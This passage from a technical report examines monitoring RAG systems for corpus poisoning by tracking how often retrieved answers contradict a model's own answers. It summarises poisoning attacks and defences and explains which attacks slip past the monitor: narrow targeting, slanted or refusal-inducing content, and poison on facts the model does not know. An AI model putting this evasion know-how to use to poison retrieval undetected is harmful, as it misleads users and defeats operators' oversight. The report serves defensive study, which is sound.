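The first term counts the real contradictions it catches and the second its false ones. Rearranging gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges:

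r = (r_obs + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator, often written J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. If poisoning raises the true rate by some amount, the measured rate rises by J times that amount.

Realistic error rates come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where a model judged whether two peer-review comments were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so Se = 0.871, Sp = 0.968 and J = 0.839. A judge of contradictions might do better or worse. With these values, the toy batch's true clean rate of 0.20 gives

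r_obs = 0.871 × 0.20 + 0.032 × 0.80 = 0.200,

which is right only because the missed and the false contradictions happen to cancel. The true poisoned rate of 0.50 gives 0.452, so the measured rise is 0.25 instead of 0.30. Applying the correction recovers the original: (0.452 + 0.968 − 1) / 0.839 = 0.50.

The table repeats the calculation for other judges. The values of 0.90 and 0.70 come from an illustration by Lee and colleagues. The last row assumes no false contradictions and uses a sensitivity of about 0.2 from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that missed most defects in automated transaction systems.

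| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Measured clean rate (true 0.20) | Measured poisoned rate (true 0.50) | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.871 | 0.968 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

An operator who only wants to know whether the rate has risen can compare raw readings, as long as the same judge scored the clean and the current batch. The correction becomes necessary when the judge changes or when the operator wants to estimate how many answers really contradict. It cannot restore what a bad judge has lost, because dividing by a small J magnifies the random error along with the signal. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

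Var(r) = [r_obs(1 − r_obs)/n + (1 − r)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of questions in the batch, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of agreeing and contradicting pairs that people labelled to measure the judge. With 94 and 70 such pairs and the error rates above, a corrected rate of 0.50 is uncertain by about ±0.05 (a 95% interval) even if the batch is unlimited. More questions don't help at that point, only more labels.

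A judge's error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. For one judge on the biology questions, J was 0.18 with one model's answers and 0.53 with the other's. Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct both models' scores could reverse the sign of the difference between them.

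Clean and poisoned batches could differ in the same way, since an attacker may choose false answers that are close to the true ones. Suppose the judge catches 87.1% of ordinary contradictions but only 60% of planted ones. The measured disagreement in the poisoned toy batch is then 0.37, and the standard correction raises it to 0.40 instead of 0.50, so the operator would underestimate the attack even after applying the correction properly. To guard against this, some of the hand-labelled pairs should contain deliberately close false answers.

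### Defences that already make the comparison

Astute RAG compares a model's memory with retrieved passages to choose a better answer to the current question. The model first writes a passage from memory without seeing the retrieved ones. It then receives all the passages, each labelled as memory or external, groups those that agree and sets aside the irrelevant ones. It proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable.

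Wang and colleagues tested this with ten Google results per question. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Astute RAG's accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG and 54.5% for the model alone. When exactly one of those two baselines was right, Astute RAG gave the correct answer about 80% of the time, whereas always trusting retrieval would have been right 52.6% of the time. The passages were ordinary search results of mixed quality, with no deliberate poisoning.

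TrustRAG was built to defend against poisoning. It first splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a suspiciously tight one. The model then writes what it knows in under 50 words, combines this with the remaining passages while filtering out conflicting material, and decides which source to rely on. Zhou and colleagues compared the defences on Natural Questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages. The table gives attack success.

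| Defence | One planted text per question | Five planted texts per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 98% |
| Astute RAG | 11% | 29% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 6% |
| TrustRAG, complete | 9% | 2% |

With one planted text, there is no tight cluster to remove, so most of the protection comes from the later stage, which compares the retrieved texts with the model's memory. With five, clustering provides nearly all the protection against the attack, although the later stage still raises accuracy from 67% to 83%. The complete system's 2% is therefore weak evidence that the comparison with memory works when poison fills the retrieved set. The Astute RAG figure is more informative because that method has no clustering stage.

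The choice of questions also helped both methods, because Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of them correctly without any passages. A model would answer far fewer questions about a company's internal procedures correctly on its own. Implementation also matters, since the adapted version of TrustRAG in Dahal and Xiong's experiment was much less effective.

RAGuard includes a step that looks similar but leaves out the internal answer. The Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP) generates one answer with all k passages and then k further answers, each with one passage removed. It gives passage i the score

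Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ),

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is gone. ZKIP discards the passage with the highest score before the final answer. With five passages this takes six calls to score them.

On Natural Questions with 10% poisoning, attack success fell from 10.1% to zero with a standard retriever, and from 7.2% to zero with one trained to resist poison. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, with between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, and planted at most one false passage per retrieved set. They acknowledge that several planted passages making the same claim would defeat the single-pass version, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Another call with all the passages removed would avoid this problem by supplying the model's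 own answer.

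## How often clean retrieval contradicts the model

In the toy batch, the clean corpus contradicted the model on two of the ten questions. Published measurements range from about 10% of questions to 80%, depending mostly on how much the model knows about the subject. Few researchers have measured the exact rate a monitor would use, so most of the figures below are for similar rates.

### Measurements on older models

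The most direct evidence comes from *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024), which examines how often models correct a mistake after reading a genuine document. In one example, a model answers that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera. To find such cases, the researchers used six datasets in which every question comes with a passage containing the answer.

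1. They asked the model each question without the passage.
2. They discarded the questions that it answered correctly, using a small trained model to decide whether two answers meant the same thing.
3. They discarded the questions where the passage implied the model's answer anyway, for instance because that answer was too broad to count as correct but wasn't false.

The remaining questions, where the internal answer is wrong and the passage does not entail it, counted as conflicts. The table gives conflicts as a percentage of all questions in each dataset.

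| Dataset | Type of question | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real search queries | 54 | 51 | 39 | 31 |
| SQuAD | Written about a Wikipedia paragraph | 67 | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| NewsQA | Written about a news article | 82 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 33 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| SearchQA | Quiz questions | 27 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
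| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several articles | 69 | 65 | 57 | 53 |

(For SearchQA with Llama 2, the paper's main results give 28%, but that count of conflicts is larger than the count of wrong answers. The appendix has a consistent count, which gives 27%.)

GPT-3.5 contradicted the passage on only a tenth of the quiz questions. On the news questions it did barely better than Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Questions that people write while looking at a passage often make little sense without it. Kortukov and colleagues give the example "Who was the main performer at this year's halftime show?", which nobody could answer without knowing the year.

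Between 91% and 98% of the wrong answers survived the third step, so the conflict rate was nearly the same as the share of questions that the model got wrong from memory. This suggests a rule of thumb for a correct corpus with a perfect retriever:

r0 ≈ 1 − closed-book accuracy.

The rule is only a starting point, because real corpora contain errors and retrievers miss passages. It is useful because many more researchers publish closed-book accuracy than conflict rates.

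### What newer models have changed

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a current frontier model, but the rate of contradiction has probably fallen a lot on familiar questions. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 93.5% of a sample of Natural Questions from memory, compared with 78.3% for GPT-4o mini and 60% to 64% for four small open models. By the rule of thumb, clean retrieval would contradict GPT-4o about 6% of the time, whereas Kortukov and colleagues measured 31% for GPT-3.5.

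That comparison depends heavily on how researchers choose the questions and score the answers. Llama 3 8B got 62% in the study just mentioned but only 38% in *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026), which also drew its questions from Natural Questions. Those scores imply clean contradiction rates of 38% and 62%. An operator therefore can't copy r0 from a paper and must measure it with the same questions and judge that the monitor will use.

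The experiments by Jin and colleagues also provide a firmer bound on how often retrieval changes a model's answer. They tested open models on 500 questions per dataset, first from memory and then with a set of passages that included the answer. A reply that goes from wrong to right has changed, so the rise in accuracy is the minimum share of replies that changed. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 35% to 75% on Natural Questions, from 62% to 89% on TriviaQA and from 32% to 90% on SQuAD. At least 39%, 27% and 58% of the replies must therefore have changed, though some may have changed from "I don't know", which a monitor would record as no answer. These minimums equal or exceed the conflict rates for Mixtral two years earlier, so clean retrieval evidently still contradicts open models of moderate size often.

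Stronger models also have high rates when the questions get harder. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, asked GPT-5 to answer from memory and check its answers, then counted the wrong answers it held with confidence. GPT-5 was confidently wrong on 49 of 127 questions from GAIA (39%) and 261 of 694 from MoNaCo (38%), two benchmarks for AI agents whose questions require several steps of research. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, it was confidently wrong on 51 of 1,266 (4%). GPT-5 had no firm answer for retrieval to contradict on most BrowseComp questions, so the low rate does not mean that it knew the answers.

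The most recent figures come from *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on changes in land use over four decades of satellite images. It compares their answers from memory with their answers when they can consult the record. Of 153 questions that a model could settle by computing from the record, Claude Opus 5.5 went from wrong to right on 47 and from right to wrong on 8, so its result changed on 36%. For GPT-6 Astra, the result changed on 56%. An answer counted as right only if the model got it right in all three attempts, so inconsistency between attempts explains some of these changes.

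GPT-6 Luna had the lowest figure of the eleven models, 25%, and was wrong both with and without the record on 111 of the 153 questions. Counting only changes between right and wrong makes such a model's memory appear to agree with the record. A monitor compares the answers themselves, so it would also count two different wrong answers as a contradiction.

### Where the contradictions come from

For questions with a single correct answer, the clean rate has three parts:

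r0 = P(only the retrieved answer is right) + P(only the internal answer is right) + P(both are wrong and they differ).

Kortukov and colleagues used only correct passages, so their figures contain only the first part. Ordinary web search involves all three. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 1,000 questions from memory and again with ten Google results per question. Exactly one of the two answers was right on 19.2% of questions (the one with retrieval on 10.1%, the one from memory on 9.1%). Ordinary RAG was 55.5% accurate in their tests, so both answers were wrong on about 35%. An unknown share of those wrong pairs also differed, so retrieval changed the answer on somewhere between 19% and 55% of questions. These figures compare final answers rather than source conflicts, but they show that a count based on correctness could miss changed answers on up to about 35% of questions.

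The first part is larger when the model knows less. Pham and Tran cite earlier research in which models were reliable on popular entities and unreliable on obscure ones, which helps explain the low rates for quiz questions. On their own benchmark of questions about Wikidata facts, a 2026 Qwen model answering from memory was wrong slightly more often than right.

Facts that changed after training have the same effect, and private documents absent from the model's training data are an even clearer case. *Wnuan* (2026) reports how retrieval affected models' scores on a company's internal questions. When at least one of the five retrieved passages came from the right area of the business, retrieval raised the base model's score by 36 points. It lowered the score of a version trained on the company's knowledge by 2.5 points, presumably because that training had already covered much of what the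 passages contained.

The second part comes from errors in the corpus, which are common even without an attacker. Pham and Tran recall the search engine that in 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had retrieved a joke from a forum. A corpus can also be out of date. *MRAG* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, when Boris Johnson was the British prime minister. A model trained in 2023 would correctly contradict that copy about who the prime minister is. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search that returns two vitamin D guidelines, one from 2010 recommending 400 units a day and one from 2020 recommending 600 to 800. Small differences in ranking may determine which one becomes the retrieved answer.

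Search results disagree on many ordinary questions. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) selected questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous, then had people read up to ten Google results for each. The results supported more than one answer for 25% of the questions. The figure was about 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how". For example, one result dated Kendrick Lamar's first album to 2003 and another dated it to 2011.

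The clean rate also depends on how strictly answers are compared. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared two answer boxes that Google shows on the same results page, using 322 searches about pregnancy and baby care. The boxes were inconsistent in 32% of cases, but only 1.8% were flat contradictions, such as yes versus no, and 18.7% were mismatched numbers. A judge that counts "six months" and "four to six months" as a contradiction will produce a much higher clean rate than one that doesn't.

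Ambiguous questions do not fit the formula, because the model's answer and the retrieved one can both be right. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a prompt that separates complementary answers from conflicts due to outdated information or misinformation. In its example of complementary answers, the correct answer depends on the city and the time of day. If the model assumes one city and the passages describe another, a careless judge records a contradiction that correcting the corpus would not remove.

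The conflict rate does not always rise as retrieval gets worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of the passages did not contain the correct answer. Most of the models they tested had the highest conflict rate when only one passage in ten contained it. The rate generally fell as more passages did, but it was also much lower when none did. Wang and colleagues suggest that when none contain the answer, the passages tend to be irrelevant, not false, so they give the model little reason to change its answer. *IRB* (2026) similarly found that frontier models that know the answer tend to keep it when retrieval goes wrong.

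A monitor that checks which answer the passages support would record many of these failures as no answer. The damaging failures are near misses, where a passage about the wrong year or person contains an answer. Dates make near misses likely. When Zhang, Xue and colleagues reworded questions so that their dates no longer matched those in the passages, the top passage contained the answer for 55% of questions, down from 86%. In a company's corpus, near misses may come from another department. No retrieved passage came from the right business area for 274 of the 707 questions in *Wnuan*.

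### How the mix of questions moves the rate

Because different types of question have such different rates, the overall rate depends on what people happen to ask. If a share w_c of the questions falls in category c, and that category has a clean rate r_c, then

r0 = Σ w_c r_c.

Suppose users ask an assistant quiz-style questions and questions about the news. The example below takes its category rates from Kortukov and colleagues' results for Mixtral, using 15% (TriviaQA) for the quiz-style questions and 78% (NewsQA) for the news questions. The numbers of questions are invented.

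| | Ordinary week | Busy news week |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 900 | 700 |
| Contradictions among them (15%) | 135 | 105 |
| News questions | 100 | 300 |
| Contradictions among them (78%) | 78 | 234 |
| Overall disagreement rate | 213/1,000 = 0.21 | 339/1,000 = 0.34 |

The model, the corpus and both category rates stay the same, yet the busy week has 126 more contradictions. An operator who looked only at the total might suspect that someone had planted false answers to one question in eight. The opposite shift is more dangerous, because if poison added 126 contradictions in the week the news died down, the overall rate would stay at 0.34 and the monitor would detect no change.

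Ordinary events, such as a product launch or the start of a school term, could cause this kind of shift. The operator should at least record the category of each question, so that the reference rate can be adjusted as the mix of questions changes.

Replacing the model can also change the rate, even if the corpus stays the same. Based on the closed-book accuracies above, upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o would cut the clean rate on Natural Questions from about 22% to 6%. Keeping the old rate as the reference for GPT-4o could hide a substantial attack.

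### Why an alarm count needs a clean count

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a count can be when it covers only poisoned data. The researchers corrupted a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, that described a large body of software. They added a record of a function that supposedly cleaned users' input before it reached a database. They then asked AI agents whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides commands in such input. When asked this directly, all nine models tested accepted the false record.

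One proposed defence was a sceptical reviewer. After the model gave its assessment, a second prompt told it to review the assessment critically and consider whether any of the data could be unreliable, without mentioning a particular threat. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran this 30 times on poisoned data and 30 times on clean data with each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts in every trial, clean or poisoned, so the poisoned trials alone would have made the reviewer look like a perfect detector.

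*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often retrieval overturns an answer the model gets right from memory, and found a less extreme version of the problem. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with three passages per question. The clean passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the poisoned ones. The table shows both experiments, with the ratio of the poisoned rate to the clean rate in the last column.

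| Signal | Model | Poisoned data | Clean data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reviewer raises doubts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sceptical reviewer raises doubts | GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 96.7% | 1.00 |
| Sceptical reviewer raises doubts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 73.3% | 1.00 |
| Retrieval overturns a correct answer | GPT-4o | 56.8% | 37.8% | 1.50 |
| Retrieval overturns a correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 41.7% | 1.35 |

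The ratio is the factor by which a single alarm should multiply the odds that the data are poisoned. At a ratio of 1, the alarm gives no information, however often it goes off. With 30 trials each, Gemini's two true rates could differ by up to about 20 percentage points, but nothing in the results suggests that they do. An overturned answer does give some information, but anyone who saw only GPT-4o's 56.8% would greatly overestimate how much, because the rate with clean passages was already two thirds as high.

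Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues had better results when they showed the reviewer the planted record and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it. With agents that queried the graph themselves, this reviewer caught between 97% and 100% of cases. But their main results for this version cover only poisoned data, so it's hard to know whether the reviewer recognised the forgery or just responded to the suggestion in the question.

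Contradictions from clean retrieval also have to be counted during ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for false entries in an AI agent's memory. The paper first estimated false alarms from sessions in which someone had poisoned the memory but the attack had failed. The detector then flagged 41% of 4,160 harmless sessions, in which agents recalled some context and sent a status email.

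### Which deployments have a usable clean rate

Poison can add contradictions only on questions where the model's own answer and the retrieval-based answer used to agree. Those are nine questions in ten when the clean contradiction rate is 0.10 but only two in ten when it is 0.80, so a high clean rate limits how much poison can raise it. A steady rate of 0.35 is more useful than one that varies between 0.10 and 0.30, as long as most questions produce two answers to compare.

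Detection is most promising for assistants that run on a strong model and answer questions about well-documented public facts, such as history, geography, established science or widely used software. For these assistants, clean retrieval could plausibly contradict the model between 5% and 40% of the time, depending on the questions and the judge. General web search is less promising because pages disagree and the mix of questions changes with the news.

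The contradiction rate is hardly usable for a system devoted to current events or one built on a small model. In one of Li and colleagues' runs on Natural Questions, a selector told in advance which questions the model could answer from memory picked only 15.6% of the questions. Identifying those questions without that information was difficult, and the model's average confidence in its wording was lower on them than on the rest. Repeated sampling worked better. Across five samples, the most common answer accounted for 89% of samples on questions the model could answer and 67% on those it couldn't, but many guesses were still consistent enough to be mistaken for known answers.

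Company wikis and other private collections are the hardest case. The model will either decline to answer or guess, so nearly every question produces a missing answer or a benign contradiction. An operator could restrict the monitor to questions about public facts, but the monitor would then miss false documents about the company's own procedures, which are probably the ones an insider would plant.

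Training the model on a trusted copy of the documents might help, since the results in *Wnuan* suggest that a model can learn much of a company's knowledge. The monitor would then have useful internal answers to compare with retrieved text, but those answers would need updating as procedures changed. The model would also learn any poison already in the copy, and its answers would then agree with the poisoned corpus.

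## Which attacks move the disagreement rate and which do not

The effect of poisoning on the disagreement rate depends on how many questions it hits and how often the new retrieved answers contradict the model where the old ones did not. A short formula relates these two quantities and shows which attacks the monitor will miss.

### The mixture formula

Split a batch into the questions whose retrieved answer has changed because of poison, a share h, and the rest, a share 1 − h. The rest still disagree at the clean rate r0. The hit questions disagree at a new rate r1, the poisoned-question rate. The rate for the whole batch is the weighted average

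r = (1 − h) r0 + h r1,

and subtracting r0 gives the shift that the monitor has to detect:

r − r0 = h (r1 − r0).

The formula assumes that, without the attack, the hit questions would have had the same disagreement rate as the others. That assumption fails in the toy batch, where r0 = 0.2, h = 0.3 and r1 = 1. The formula gives r = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, but the actual rate was 0.5 because the model and the clean corpus had agreed on all three hit questions. An attacker who targets well-known facts therefore moves the rate more than the formula predicts, and one who targets obscure facts moves it less.

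When the corpus is correct, the internal and retrieved answers agree only on questions the model can answer, so the model's knowledge limits how many contradictions poison can add. If K is the share of hit questions that the model can answer from memory (distinct from k, the size of the retrieved set), the disagreement rate shifts by at most about h × K.

It can be smaller, because a planted answer sometimes matches a mistake the model already makes. Suppose this happens on a share c of the hit questions that the model gets wrong. With a clean corpus, the hit questions would have disagreed at the rate 1 − K. With poison they all disagree except where the mistakes match, so r1 = 1 − c(1 − K) and the shift is

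h [K − c(1 − K)].

For questions with many possible wrong answers, c is usually small. But false documents that support a popular misconception could match the model's own errors so often that the disagreement rate falls.

The table gives two worked examples, in disagreements per 1,000 questions. The model's own answers are fairly accurate in the first (r0 = 0.30, r1 = 0.90) and mostly inaccurate in the second (r0 = 0.80, r1 = 0.90).

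| Hit share h | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 800 |
| 1% | 306 | 801 |
| 5% | 330 | 805 |
| 10% | 360 | 810 |
| 50% | 600 | 850 |

On the familiar subject, an attack that changes half the retrieved answers doubles the number of contradictions from 300 to 600, while one that changes 1% adds only six, which could easily be lost in random variation. On the unfamiliar subject, even the largest attack adds only 50, about as many as an attack on 8% of the questions would add on the familiar one. The next section covers how many questions it takes to tell 330 contradictions from 300.

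### Estimating how many answers have changed

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the hit share:

h = (r − r0) / (r1 − r0).

With the familiar subject's values, a measured rate of 0.36 gives h = 0.06/0.60 = 0.10, or one retrieved answer in ten.

The operator has to measure r1 in a test, because live traffic doesn't show which questions an attacker has hit. The operator copies the corpus to an isolated system so that the test can't mislead users, then adds false documents about a sample of real user questions and keeps the questions whose retrieved answer changes. The value of r1 is the share of those questions whose new retrieved answer contradicts the model's internal answer.

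If the same judge measures r, r0 and r1, its errors mostly cancel. Each difference in the formula shrinks by the same factor J, so the ratio stays the same. This holds as long as the judge recognises real planted answers and test ones equally well.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the test resembles the attack. If the true r1 were 0.60, the same measured rate of 0.36 would mean that 20% of retrieved answers had changed, not 10%. The operator can set a lower limit without a test. Each hit question can add at most one contradiction, so if poison caused the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.36, it must have hit at least 6% of the questions. This limit covers only poison added after the operator measured r0, because r0 already includes the effect of any earlier poison.

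### The closest published evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this monitor, which would measure the disagreement rate over a batch before and after poisoning the corpus, so values for h and r1 have to come from experiments with other aims.

Pham and Tran come closest to measuring the effect on r1. They gave models each question with a correct context and with a wrong one, and measured how far each context shifted the probabilities for the first word of the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong context caused a larger shift on 68% of 300 questions. Its average shift was 0.069 larger, compared with an overall level of about 0.37. With a Qwen model, the difference was only 0.008.

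Wrong contexts therefore conflict with the model's memory more than correct ones do, as the monitor requires, but not on every question. These numbers don't translate directly into r1, since a shift in probabilities may not change the answer. Pham and Tran also chose which context each question received, so their experiment doesn't show how many questions an attacker could reach.

### Attacks that hit many questions

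In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the breadth of an attack while keeping its strength per query the same. They used 300 queries on a scientific collection and 323 on a medical one, with five planted documents for each. In the narrow version, they tested each query with only its own five documents added, which made up 0.10% of the scientific corpus and 0.14% of the medical one. In the broad version, they added the documents for all the queries at once, which raised those shares to 22% and 31%.

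With a retriever that combined word matching and similarity of meaning, the narrow attack got at least one planted document into the top ten for 100% of scientific queries and 91% of medical ones. The broad attack did so for 100% of both. The narrow attack was nearly as dangerous to any single query it targeted, but it would raise the disagreement rate of a batch far less. If one of the 300 scientific queries is under attack, the hit share is about 1/300 at most, which would raise the rate by 0.002 in the familiar-subject example. The broad attack could in principle hit every query and raise the rate by 0.60.

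Broad attacks can also affect queries other than the ones each planted document was written for. With one of the other retrievers, 97% of medical queries returned a planted document, but only 81% returned one written for that query. At least 16% returned only documents planted for other queries.

Sung and colleagues measured retrieval, not answers, so their figures are upper limits on h. Their planted documents carried stray instructions instead of false answers. Under the broad attack, 41% of scientific queries and 52% of medical ones still had a relevant genuine document in the top ten.

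Planting many documents does not guarantee a large hit share. Kumar and colleagues ran 1,000 questions against corpora with different proportions of rewritten, false passages. The last column is calculated from their success rates.

| Poisoned share | Questions for which poison reached the retrieved candidates | Questions on which it misled the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 |
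| 20% | 139 | 4 |

At 20% poisoning, the hit share h was between 0.4% and 13.9%, depending on how many of the 139 retrieved sets supported a false answer that the model ignored. Kumar and colleagues did not tune their passages to the retriever and warn that their results may underestimate real attacks. PoisonedRAG had a far greater effect while poisoning only a tiny share of the corpus, so a large poisoned share does not imply a high h, nor a small one a low h.

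Yang, Ma and Du (2026) show the effect on answers more clearly in *RAGSTRESS*. They built a knowledge base from multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with one clean document and twelve corrupted versions of it for each question. They tested five models on 700 of the questions, controlling which versions the retriever could return. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean documents only | Documents asserting a wrong answer | All versions mixed |
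|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 99 | 52 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 100 | 50 | 91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 | 100 | 30 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 99 | 27 | 75 |

The second column gives a high estimate of K, because models can guess on multiple-choice questions and have probably seen many of these in training. With K, we can use the formula to project how much the disagreement rate would rise if every retrieved answer were false. Each question has three wrong options, so a model's wrong answers might match the planted one a third of the time (c = 1/3). The rate would then rise by 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues did not measure these rates, and they deliberately made some planted answers easy to confuse with the right one, which would make matches more common. If the planted answers matched more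 than 73% of Llama's wrong answers, its disagreement rate would fall.

The type of corruption also matters. Documents that asserted or argued for a wrong answer overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that models had got right with clean documents, while documents with mistyped numbers or uninformative filler overturned fewer than 10%. Filler supports no answer, so it would mostly show up in the monitor as a rise in missing answers.

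When all the versions were available, about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted, yet accuracy was only 5 to 24 percentage points lower than with clean documents. Half of the corrupted versions did not state a wrong answer, and the retrieved passages often still included genuine evidence. Therefore, h can be much lower than the share of corrupted passages, even in a heavily contaminated corpus.

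Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its accuracy when the documents were false, although its accuracy from memory was slightly lower than Qwen3-32B's. A monitor that counted answer changes instead of source conflicts would therefore miss much of the attack.

### Attacks on a few questions

A narrow attack can be very effective against its targets and have almost no effect on other questions. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 100 documents, each aimed at a different question, among the 2.7 million passages of the Natural Questions corpus. The system answered 62% of 100 unrelated questions correctly before the documents were added and 61% after, and none of the five passages it retrieved for each question was a planted document. In the main experiment, which attacked one question at a time, the same kind of document succeeded on 82% of its targets.

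A monitor that sampled only the unrelated questions would have had a hit share of zero. With a sample of 100, the true share of unrelated questions that retrieve a planted document could still be as high as 3.7%, but there is no sign that it is. (Fifteen of the replies changed in some way, although the retrieved set had changed for only one question, so a monitor that compared exact wording would have picked up mostly noise.)

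Retrieval probably contradicted the model often on the target questions, making r1 high. Astute RAG, which weighs retrieved passages against the model's memory, reduced the attack's success from 82% to 30%, which suggests that the model's own answers often differed from the poisoned passages. The difficulty for the monitor would have been finding the target questions. Attackers also have a reason to keep h low even when nobody is counting disagreements. Zhao and colleagues note that damage to unrelated answers could prompt an administrator to inspect the corpus.

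The operator can partly make up for this by calculating the rate separately for each topic. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions, 500 of them about one product, and an attacker changes the answers to 100 of those 500. With r0 = 0.30 and r1 = 0.90, this adds 60 contradictions, which raises the overall rate from 0.300 to 0.306 and the product's rate from 0.30 to 0.42. Rates are noisier for small groups of questions, so this works best for topics that users ask about often.

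The hit share also depends on how the monitor counts repeated questions. If one question makes up 5% of all traffic, a false answer to it gives a hit share of 0.05 when the monitor counts every request, but almost zero when it counts each distinct question once. Counting every request reflects the number of people affected, but one popular question can then dominate the rate.

### Poison where the model has no answer of its own

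An attack can also affect many questions without changing the disagreement rate if the model has no knowledge that contradicts the poison. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied AI agents that consult public write-ups while looking for ways to exploit security flaws. They planted false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities, for example that some safeguard made an attack impossible.

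Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities, including the Log4Shell flaw of 2021. The other eight vulnerabilities were newer than its training data, and it adopted the false claims about seven of them. It rejected the claim about the eighth, which concerned the Redis database, by citing specific knowledge of how Redis runs scripts. An earlier Claude model had adopted that claim.

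The agent presumably had no firm answer of its own for the seven adopted claims, so a monitor would record either a missing answer or a guess. Guesses about unfamiliar facts contradict true documents about as often as they contradict false ones, so r1 stays close to r0.

Park and colleagues sort claims by the evidence that could refute them: the code in front of the agent, the model's own knowledge, or runtime behavior the agent could not observe. A disagreement monitor helps only when the model's own knowledge is enough to refute the claim. This explanation fits the results well, but it is partly based on them, because Park and colleagues classified the newer vulnerabilities by which claims the agent had adopted. Adopting a claim also doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge to refute it, since models often follow passages that contradict what they know.

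As the Redis case suggests, the operator could raise K by taking internal answers from a more recent model than the one that serves users, as long as that model also supplied the answers behind r0 and r1.

Other attacks keep r1 low because they make no factual claim that the model could contradict. These include making the system refuse to answer, inserting a malicious link and slanting its opinion on a disputed subject. Kumar and colleagues exclude opinion manipulation from the scope of their own defence because a question with several acceptable answers has no stable answer to compare with.

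### How chunking and reranking reduce the hit share

Many working systems process documents more heavily than the systems in most poisoning experiments do. They split each document into short chunks before indexing it, then use a reranker, a second model that reads the retrieved candidates alongside the question and keeps the best few. Either step can remove poison before it reaches the language model.

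Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG with six language models on three datasets. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84% to 93% of target questions with a retriever alone, but on only 12% to 17% when chunking and reranking were added. An attack they designed for the longer pipeline succeeded on 89% to 96%.

Suppose the attacker targets 10% of the questions in a batch, with r0 = 0.30 and r1 = 0.90, and that each successful attack changes the retrieved answer.

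| Attack and pipeline | Assumed success | Hit share h | Shift in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever alone | 90% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| PoisonedRAG, chunking and reranking | 15% | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Adapted attack, chunking and reranking | 92% | 0.092 | 0.055 |

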